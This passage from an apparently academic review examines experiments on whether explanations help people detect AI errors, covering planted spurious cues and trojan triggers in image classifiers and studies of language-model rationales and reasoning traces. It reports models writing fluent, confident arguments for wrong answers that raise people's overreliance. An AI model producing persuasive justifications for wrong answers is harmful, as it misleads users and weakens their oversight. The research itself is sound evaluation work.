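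The difference of 0.24 in *d′* is uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 0.27 even if all 1,800 judgements were independent, so the true improvement in discrimination could be zero. The increase in rejected errors is far too large to be due to chance.

Being more willing to reject labels helps only if errors are common or especially harmful. The system was right on 88.6% of all test photographs, compared with half of those used in the experiment. If people behaved the same way with the system's actual error rate, those who saw one species would judge 83% of the labels correctly and those who saw five would judge 76%, while someone who accepted every label would score 88.6%. Showing five species gives higher accuracy than showing one only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong.

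At the system's real accuracy, showing the rival species would prevent about three accepted errors and cause about ten wrongful rejections in every hundred labels. That is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right label, which may well be true in medicine. It is also worthwhile if a rejection only sends the case to an expert who has time for it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the display could reduce people's confidence too much when decisions are urgent.

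The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows that five species work better than one on a balanced test, but not that either works better than the label alone. The 2022 experiment suggests that photographs of the predicted species make a weak baseline. People shown such photographs accepted 67% of wrong labels, compared with 59% among people given no explanation. *PCNN* cites this experiment but reports the 67% as 81.5%, which was the group's acceptance rate for all labels.

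### What the more successful displays share

Neighbours helped most clearly on ImageNet in 2021, where people knew the objects and could see that a bee-eater lacked a lorikeet's colours. With birds, which most people know less well, the displays that raised accuracy gave people some reason to doubt the label. CHM-Corr's boxes sometimes revealed a poor match, and its photographs were more varied than the kNN classifier's. When both classifiers mistook one kind of flycatcher for another, all three people who saw CHM-Corr's display rejected the label, while all four who saw the kNN display accepted it. *PCNN* gave people a more direct reason for doubt by showing them the alternatives.

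The successful displays were also small, with three to five photographs. Nguyen and colleagues chose five partly because people had found it hard to interpret ten or more, as in ProtoPNet's explanations. People cannot find the true class among the rival examples if it is not one of the few shown. This is seldom a problem for birds, because the right species was among the classifier's top five predictions for 97.5% of the test photographs.

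All these experiments used photographs or handwritten digits. The re-ranking method behind *PCNN* also made classifiers of cars and dogs more accurate, by at most three points, but the researchers tested people only on birds. Evidence from text and tables is more limited. Seeing similar hotel reviews helped Lai and Tan's participants about as much as seeing random highlights, and Chen and colleagues' encouraging results with similar cases were exploratory.

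Comparison may also be harder with such material, because people can take in five photographs at a glance but have to read five biographies to compare them, which can take longer than judging the original case. If people weigh effort as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, many would skip the comparison and accept the label. A system could shorten the work by marking the passages that differ, but people would then depend on it to choose the differences that matter.

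## Finding a fault in the model itself

A classifier that recognizes birds by the sky behind them will label most photographs of birds correctly. Someone who checks its labels one at a time may not notice the fault until a bird appears indoors. People therefore sometimes have to judge a model as a whole, ideally before anyone relies on it. Researchers test whether explanations help with this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people find it. The fault is often reliance on a spurious cue, a feature such as the sky that accompanies a label in the training data but has no real connection with it.

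### Wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues included an early test of this kind in their 2016 paper on LIME. They trained a simple classifier on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction.

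| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The test was unusually easy, so these results are weak evidence that explanations are a dependable way to find faults. Both errors pointed to snow, and twelve students had suspected it before they saw any explanations. Being asked how the classifier worked also prompted everyone to look for a pattern. Snow is easy to see and name, and anyone can tell that a classifier shouldn't use it to identify a wolf.

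The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the explanations might have lowered their trust in a good one too. No group answered twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds because they looked at the photographs again.

In another experiment in the paper, crowd workers compared two classifiers of messages about atheism and Christianity. The first was the one that relied on words such as "Posting", and the second was trained after the researchers had removed many such words from the data. The second was about five points less accurate on messages held back from training but about twelve points more accurate on web pages about the same subjects, so someone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. After seeing explanations for a few messages, most people chose the better one.

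Other crowd workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use. After three rounds of marking and retraining, each taking a worker less than four minutes, the classifiers did much better on the web pages.

### Faulty dog classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested a wider range of faults and included a sound model for comparison. They used a ResNet-50 image classifier that told ten dog breeds apart, in five conditions:

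| Condition | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Sound model | Trained it normally |
| Spurious backgrounds | Gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees |
| Random labels | Assigned the training labels at random |
| Reset top layer | Replaced the weights of the last layer with random ones |
| Unfamiliar breeds | Trained it normally, then tested it on breeds it had never seen |

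The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells such classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's labels and saliency maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

The experiment used three kinds of map. Gradient maps use the pixel derivatives alone, like the maps of Simonyan and colleagues. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a black image to the photograph. The median ratings for three of the conditions were:

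| Condition | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the model with the reset layer and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds. In these two conditions and with random labels, they relied mainly on the predicted labels and rarely on the maps. They didn't need the maps, because anyone who can distinguish breeds as different as a pug and a Saint Bernard can see from the labels that such a model does not work.

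There was no such sign with the model trained on spurious backgrounds, because participants saw photographs with the same backgrounds as in training. The model could get the labels right by relying on the backgrounds. For each kind of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some recommended the model anyway.

The maps may have had some effect, since people who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated this model two points lower than the sound model. But the experiment had no group without maps, and participants may have noticed for themselves that every beagle stood in a canyon. With integrated gradients, the average rating was slightly higher for the model with spurious backgrounds (3.05) than for the sound model (2.81).

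Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test without participants to check whether maps can reveal at all that a model relies on the background. They trained a smaller network on images of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds correctly 97% of the time when the animals were absent. The researchers then compared its maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to zero for unrelated ones. The three methods from the human experiment scored between 0.62 and 0.70, so the maps showed the fault, at least in this simpler network.

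Other faults were hard to see in the maps. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label. Some methods not used in the human experiment produced nearly the same map even after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random ones.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar. People might pay more attention to the maps on a task where they cannot judge the labels, but they would also know less about what the maps should highlight.

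### When nobody knows the cue

In that experiment, every photograph shown for the faulty model contained its spurious cue. A developer checking a finished model may not have such images. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

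The researchers planted three cues in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. To confirm that a model *f* relied on the cue for class *j*, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and measured how often its answer changed to *j*:

Spurious score = *P*( *f*(*x* with the cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

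They counted a model as faulty if this score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps usually highlighted it, but they often did so for sound models too. On the dog photographs, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and from 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. The maps showed the blurred background poorly, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35.

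The researchers also tested a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To use it, someone collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images by the network's internal activations. This gives a direction that represents the concept. The TCAV score measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to changes in that direction. When someone tested for the cue, the scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When nobody tested for it, the scores for other concepts looked much the same in faulty and sound models.

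A third method, influence functions, ranks training images by how much giving each one more weight would change the model's error on a test image. This can expose the tag if someone chooses a test image with a tag and notices that the top-ranked training images have one too.

In the human experiment, 200 people judged dog classifiers on the same scale as before. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

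| What people saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were told nothing, all three explanations reduced the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. The explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the sound model, so people who saw them may have become more suspicious generally.

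Only people who had been warned about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. The warning alone didn't help, since people who received it but saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. TCAV may have helped more than saliency maps because it scores a named concept, so someone who already suspects that concept can check its score. With a saliency map, the person still has to notice the highlighted cue and decide whether it matters. The experiment did not test this explanation.

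### Letting people describe the patterns

People can sometimes name a cue that nobody has described to them if the task makes it visible. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) did this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* by simplifying the model itself. An image classifier's last layer usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, too many for anyone to inspect for every class.

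The researchers replaced this layer with a sparse one, in which most of the weights are zero. For the simpler case of linear regression, the method finds the weights β that minimize

(1/2*N*) · ‖*X*β + β₀ − *y*‖² + λ · [ ½(1 − α) · ‖β‖² + α · ‖β‖₁ ]

The first term is the error on *N* training examples with features *X* and targets *y*. The second term penalizes large weights. Its last part, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features in use. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 72.2% accuracy with 20 to 30 features per class, compared with 74.0% for the original.

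Crowd workers then looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They said whether the images shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. They found a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse model than for the original. One pattern was a chain-link fence, which counted towards the label "ballplayer", and another was water, which counted towards "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences and water into other photographs, the sparse model's labels changed accordingly.

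The sparse layer also helped people trace individual errors. For more than 30% of the photographs that the sparse model misclassified, switching off a single feature corrected the label. Workers who saw an artificial image representing the leading feature for the wrong label said it matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. They did not know the true label or the predicted one, so they were probably responding to something in the photograph.

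Wong and colleagues also found a fault themselves, in a language model that labels comments as toxic or harmless. Earlier researchers had retrained the model to stop treating words for religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity. Using the sparse version, Wong and colleagues found that the model now treated these words as signs of harmlessness. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the label to harmless 74% of the time in the sparse model and 62% in the standard one.

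Both examples suggest that people can discover cues they did not expect, but the crowd workers had a lot of help. The researchers chose the feature, found images that brought it out, and asked directly about the surroundings. The workers never had to decide whether the whole model was sound. No one had a complete list of the model's spurious cues, so the experiment cannot show how many the workers missed.

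Researchers can avoid this last problem by planting trojans, as *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) proposes. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong label whenever an image contains a trigger. In one case, the network learned to label red wolves as geese when the image contained a patch with a strawberry on it. Searching for the trigger resembles searching for an unknown fault in a real model, but the researchers know what the trigger is.

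Feature synthesis tools generate new images that make a model produce a chosen output, and someone looking for a trojan can check these images for signs of its trigger. A saliency map can reveal a trigger only if the image it explains contains one, but a synthesized image might reveal the trigger without such an example. Some triggers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* were objects that occur naturally in photographs, and these may be the most realistic kind.

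### Data scientists and planted data errors

Professional experience does not guarantee that people will find a fault. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use two common tools, through interviews with six people, observations of eleven and a survey of 197. One tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features. The other builds generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate effect for each feature, so people can plot each effect on its own.

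The eleven data scientists explored data with planted errors and said what problems they suspected. For one error, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 with the average age, 38, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. For another, several columns contained the same information, which can split that information's importance among them and make each column seem less important than the information is. Four of the eleven mentioned the missing values and three mentioned the redundant columns, according to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022).

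Jude (2020) writes in a course summary of *Interpreting Interpretability* that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. The study had no comparison group without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools made people more or less likely to notice the errors.

### Checking whether the information is there

If people miss a fault, either the explanation did not contain enough information to reveal it, or it did and they failed to use it. Chen and colleagues developed a method called SimEvals to distinguish these possibilities. They train a machine-learning model as a simulated participant, using the same information people would see. If the simulated participant cannot learn to find the fault, people probably won't find it either.

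For the missing ages, the researchers created many datasets, some with the error and some without, and trained a model *fᵢ* on each. Each example for the simulated user consisted of *S* people's records **x**ⱼ from one dataset, with the model's predictions and the explanations *E*:

{ ( **x**ⱼ, *fᵢ*(**x**ⱼ), *E*(**x**ⱼ, *fᵢ*) ) }, for *j* = 1, …, *S*

The right answer was 1 if the dataset contained the error and 0 if it did not. The researchers then tested the simulated user on new examples.

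They also ran the task with 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of information. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. Each example showed 1,000 records as scatter plots.

| What was shown | Simulated user, 10 records | Simulated user, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| GAM | 88% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 57% | 76% | 48% |
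| Predictions only | 57% | 67% | 41% |

People did significantly better with SHAP or GAMs than with LIME or predictions alone, as the simulated user's results had suggested. With LIME or predictions alone, they did no better than chance. The number of records also mattered. Even with SHAP, the simulated user was right only 63% of the time with a single record, so a researcher who showed people one explanation at a time might wrongly conclude that SHAP is useless for this fault.

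With 1,000 records, SHAP contained enough information to identify the error every time, but people were right only two-thirds of the time. Better plots or more practice might help them use that information. With LIME, the simulated user also struggled, so a better display alone would probably help less.

Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests, because people may still miss the fault when the simulated user scores high. A low score is also inconclusive, since a different kind of model might have found the information.

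The simulated user also learns from examples labeled to show which datasets have the error, and the crowd workers received similar feedback during practice, so both could learn what the error looks like before the test. The eleven data scientists had to work out for themselves what kind of error to look for, which is closer to what a developer faces with a new model.

### Why it helps to know what to look for

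A saliency map explains one image at a time, so it can reveal that the model relies on a hospital tag only if the image contains one. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag. Someone who examines maps for 20 random X-rays has an 18% chance of seeing at least one tag, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. They would need to examine 69 maps for a 50% chance, or about 1,040 if only one X-ray in 1,500 had the tag. An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can examine only the X-rays that have it.

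Knowing the cue also helps people interpret what they see. The highlighted part of an X-ray might be a tag, a bone or an ordinary shadow, and a map can highlight the tag even if the model ignores it. Someone who isn't looking for a particular fault has to decide whether the model should be using each highlighted patch. The answer was obvious in the wolf-and-husky test, but in medicine it may take an expert to tell an irrelevant mark from a sign of disease.

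But an engineer who suspects a cue can test it more directly by adding the tag to X-rays without it, removing it from others, and seeing whether the diagnoses change. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to confirm that their faulty models relied on the planted cues, and Wong and colleagues used it to check the fences and the water. Neither test needed a saliency map. An explanation is therefore most valuable when it suggests a cue that nobody had suspected, but people in these experiments had the most trouble finding faults when they did not know what to look for.

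## Written explanations and reasoning traces from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Unlike a heatmap, such an explanation lets readers check each step for false statements or conclusions that do not follow. But the same model writes both the answer and the explanation, and it can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT to argue for and against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim. A careful reader can see the mistake without knowing astronomy, but someone who skims notices only the confident tone and the facts from Wikipedia.

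A written rationale or reasoning trace may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Most experiments therefore show people the text before they decide and measure whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Convincing text beside wrong answers

Si and colleagues had 80 crowd workers each judge whether twenty claims were true. Half the claims were false, and other people had written them all to be hard to verify. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third group saw ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation, which it had based on the same passages. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims.

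| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. Showing people both the explanation and the passages reduced this overreliance, but they were no more accurate than with the passages alone. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the explanation rather than the verdict.

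In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including its wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. Clickable sources worked better than explanations because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

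Medical training does not remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which an AI had named one finding, such as pneumonia. The AI was right 70% of the time. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports.

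Accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with both together. They liked the text best and thought the AI was less accurate with saliency maps than with text, although the same classifier produced the findings in both.

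Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The explanations did the most harm when they were largely correct but the AI's finding was wrong. In those cases, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. For instance, a sentence may accurately describe a shadow at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who sees that the description matches the X-ray may take this as support for the diagnosis.

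Text and saliency maps together helped when the AI gave a good explanation for a right finding or a poor one for a wrong finding. In those cases, people were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation in one comparison and 4.3 points more accurate in another. But doctors cannot identify these cases in advance, because they do not yet know whether the finding is right.

### Exam problems that people could not easily check

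In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems their participants would struggle to solve, because people who can work out the answer themselves do not need the explanation. The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to read an explanation but usually not enough to verify the answer.

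The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from the rest of the set. The groups differed in what they saw with the answer:

- Nothing else.
- The full reasoning trace that R1 had written before answering.
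- A summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- A one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after receiving the problem and the answer, and had instructions to defend the answer even if it was wrong.
- A two-sided explanation from the same model, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If people accept *A* right answers and *B* wrong ones,

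False trust = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

Overreliance is the same *B* divided by the number of wrong answers people saw. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If an explanation leads people to accept a few more wrong answers and many more right ones, overreliance rises and false trust falls.

The share of wrong answers that each group accepted can be calculated from two published figures. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all answers, and 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, they accepted 2 × 0.573 × 0.473, or 54.2%, of the wrong ones. The table also lists the sensitivity *d′*, calculated from the acceptance rates.

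| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer significantly increased false trust compared with seeing the answer alone. But in their own figures, the people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust. They suggest in a footnote that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but people in the other groups knew no more. If the differences between the groups are real, every kind of explanation reduced false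 trust.

The paper also concludes that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But full traces did about as well by *d′*, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while people who saw two-sided explanations accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

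One-sided explanations come closest to fitting the paper's warning, because people who read them accepted the most wrong answers. But these readers still had lower false trust than people who saw only the answer, because their acceptance of right answers rose more than their acceptance of wrong ones.

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Each group judged about a hundred right answers and a hundred wrong ones. Even if all the judgements were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 14 percentage points for the share of wrong answers accepted and about 0.5 for *d′*. The largest difference in wrong answers accepted in the table is 11 points, and no observed difference in *d′* reaches 0.5. People who saw full traces or one-sided explanations accepted 14 to 15 points more of the right answers than the answer-only group did. That is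 slightly more than the margin of about 13 points for those comparisons, but the real margin is probably wider. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

(right answers / wrong answers) × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

In this experiment, the first ratio was 1. If R1 had been right on 90% of the problems and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed, false trust would have been 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the full trace. Someone who accepted every answer would have had a false trust of 10%. A low figure may therefore reflect the model's accuracy more than how well people checked its answers.

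### Who benefited from the traces

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Some said they knew it immediately, although the problems were chosen to prevent this. In the answer-only group, participants correctly judged 80% of the answers to problems whose solutions they said they knew, compared with 47% of the answers to other problems.

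The experiment was meant to put people in front of problems they could not solve. Among participants who said they were in that position, full traces gave the highest accuracy (58.9%, against 56.7% with two-sided explanations) and the lowest false trust (43.9%, against 45.9%). Two-sided explanations did best among participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time, perhaps because these participants could judge which of the competing arguments was sound. These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so the comparisons are even less certain.

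People found the traces less useful than the other texts. They said 56.5% of the traces helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written those afterwards. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful. However, they judged fewer answers correctly when they called the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

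A confusing trace may therefore have been a useful warning. The published rates imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. A rewritten explanation can lose this warning, because the second model produces a tidy argument even when the original trace was confusing. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

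### Arguments on both sides

Unless it contains a visible mistake, a one-sided explanation gives the reader no reason to reject the answer. A two-sided explanation always includes objections, but these help only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong. Otherwise, they make people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike.

An example from Palod and colleagues' paper shows how weak the objections can be. R1 had solved an integral correctly. The objections to its answer included that it might have misused a symmetry rule, made a sign error or forgotten a factor of one half. A model could raise the same objections to almost any answer to that problem, and a reader who cannot do the integral has no way to rule them out.

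The results still suggest that the two-sided explanations did more than make people suspicious. If people had only become more reluctant to accept answers, they would have accepted fewer correct ones, but they accepted correct answers about seven percentage points more often than the answer-only group did.

Si and colleagues found a more limited benefit in 2023. They showed one group ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, without a verdict. This group relied on wrong explanations less than people who saw one explanation with a verdict, but was no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia passages. The argument about Neptune's moons came from this part of the study. Readers who noticed that it contradicted itself had good reason to believe the other side, but some false arguments contain no contradiction to notice.

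### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues tested explanations from language models on two kinds of reasoning and got very different results. In the visual task, people worked out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chose the missing panel from eight options. In their study, 27 master's students first solved these puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation.

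The explanations made participants more confident in their choices but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 before they saw the answer, 3.61 after, and 3.81 with the explanation.

A second study compared separate groups of twenty students. Without help, students solved 24.6% of the puzzles. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, the groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four kinds of help. The group with written explanations had the lowest error recovery rate, 16.2%, and the group that saw the AI's probability for each option had the highest, 37.5%. The overall difference in recovery rates across the four groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = .055).

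The difference between 16.2% and 37.5% may not come from the explanations. The group with written explanations saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the group with probabilities saw answers from a network trained specifically on these puzzles. The researchers also had to choose different puzzles for the two groups to keep the AIs equally accurate. Some of the wrong answers may have been easier to recognize.

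The third study used LSAT questions. All four groups saw answers from ChatGPT running GPT-5, which were again right 60% of the time. One group also saw ChatGPT's written explanations, another saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and a third saw the probability ChatGPT stated for each option.

| What people saw on LSAT questions | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
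|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and more accurate than ChatGPT alone. About 16 of the 24 points they gained over the answer-only group came from accepting more right answers, and the other 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether these people were more accurate than they would have been on their own.

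The evidence on error recovery is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports the same test statistic and effect size for both, H(3) = 22.30 and ε² = 0.254. Two different measures are very unlikely to match like this, so one pair of numbers is probably a copying mistake. Separate comparisons between the groups support the accuracy result, but the paper reports none for recovery. The twenty people in the explanation group faced four errors each and corrected 38 of the 80, while the twenty in the answer-only group corrected 22 of 80. The margin of error for that 20-percentage-point difference is at least 15 points.

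The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gain. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about each of the four options, describing what it said and how it related to the argument. These explanations resembled Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations more than a defence of one answer. Even when ChatGPT chose the wrong option, its comment on the right one may have helped people recognize it. Cohen and colleagues did not compare these explanations with ones that covered only the chosen option.

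### Finding the faulty step

A reasoning trace should help people find where a mistake is, as well as suspect that there is one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a solution. GPT-5 answered arithmetic, factual and logical problems, and the researchers kept only those it got right in all six formats. They then inserted a single error, a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Fifty people checked a mix of correct and altered solutions for errors and said which format they preferred.

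| Format | Preferred by | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice among several attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

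The remaining participants had no overall preference. Plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results on both measures of error finding. More people preferred the format with a plan, but readers located far fewer of its errors. Participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation. They located most of its errors but also reported more nonexistent errors than with any other format.

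The differences in false alarms are uncertain because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The rates of 20.8% and 7.7% probably correspond to five of 24 sound solutions and two of 26. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in located errors is less likely to be due to chance, but it may come from the wording, length or position of the planted errors, since each format had its own text.

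Some errors are much harder to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one situation, described in a picture and a short text, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

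They reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact chains. To notice a missing step, a reader has to know what the reasoning should have included. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models that handle both text and images.

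A confident tone, with phrases such as "it is evident that", reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. This estimate combines intact and altered reasoning chains, so people may have become less willing to report errors in general without becoming worse at recognizing them. The tone did not significantly change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

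People who agreed with the verdict trusted the model more and reported fewer errors. They may have checked the reasoning less carefully because they liked its conclusion. Finding errors could also have made people less likely to agree, since a contradiction is a reason to reject the verdict.

Real traces are usually longer than the texts in these experiments, and models often revise earlier steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built an interactive display called ReasonDiag to make such traces easier to check (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). Nine experienced users had told them that long traces were repetitive and that it was hard to see which statements a conclusion depended on.

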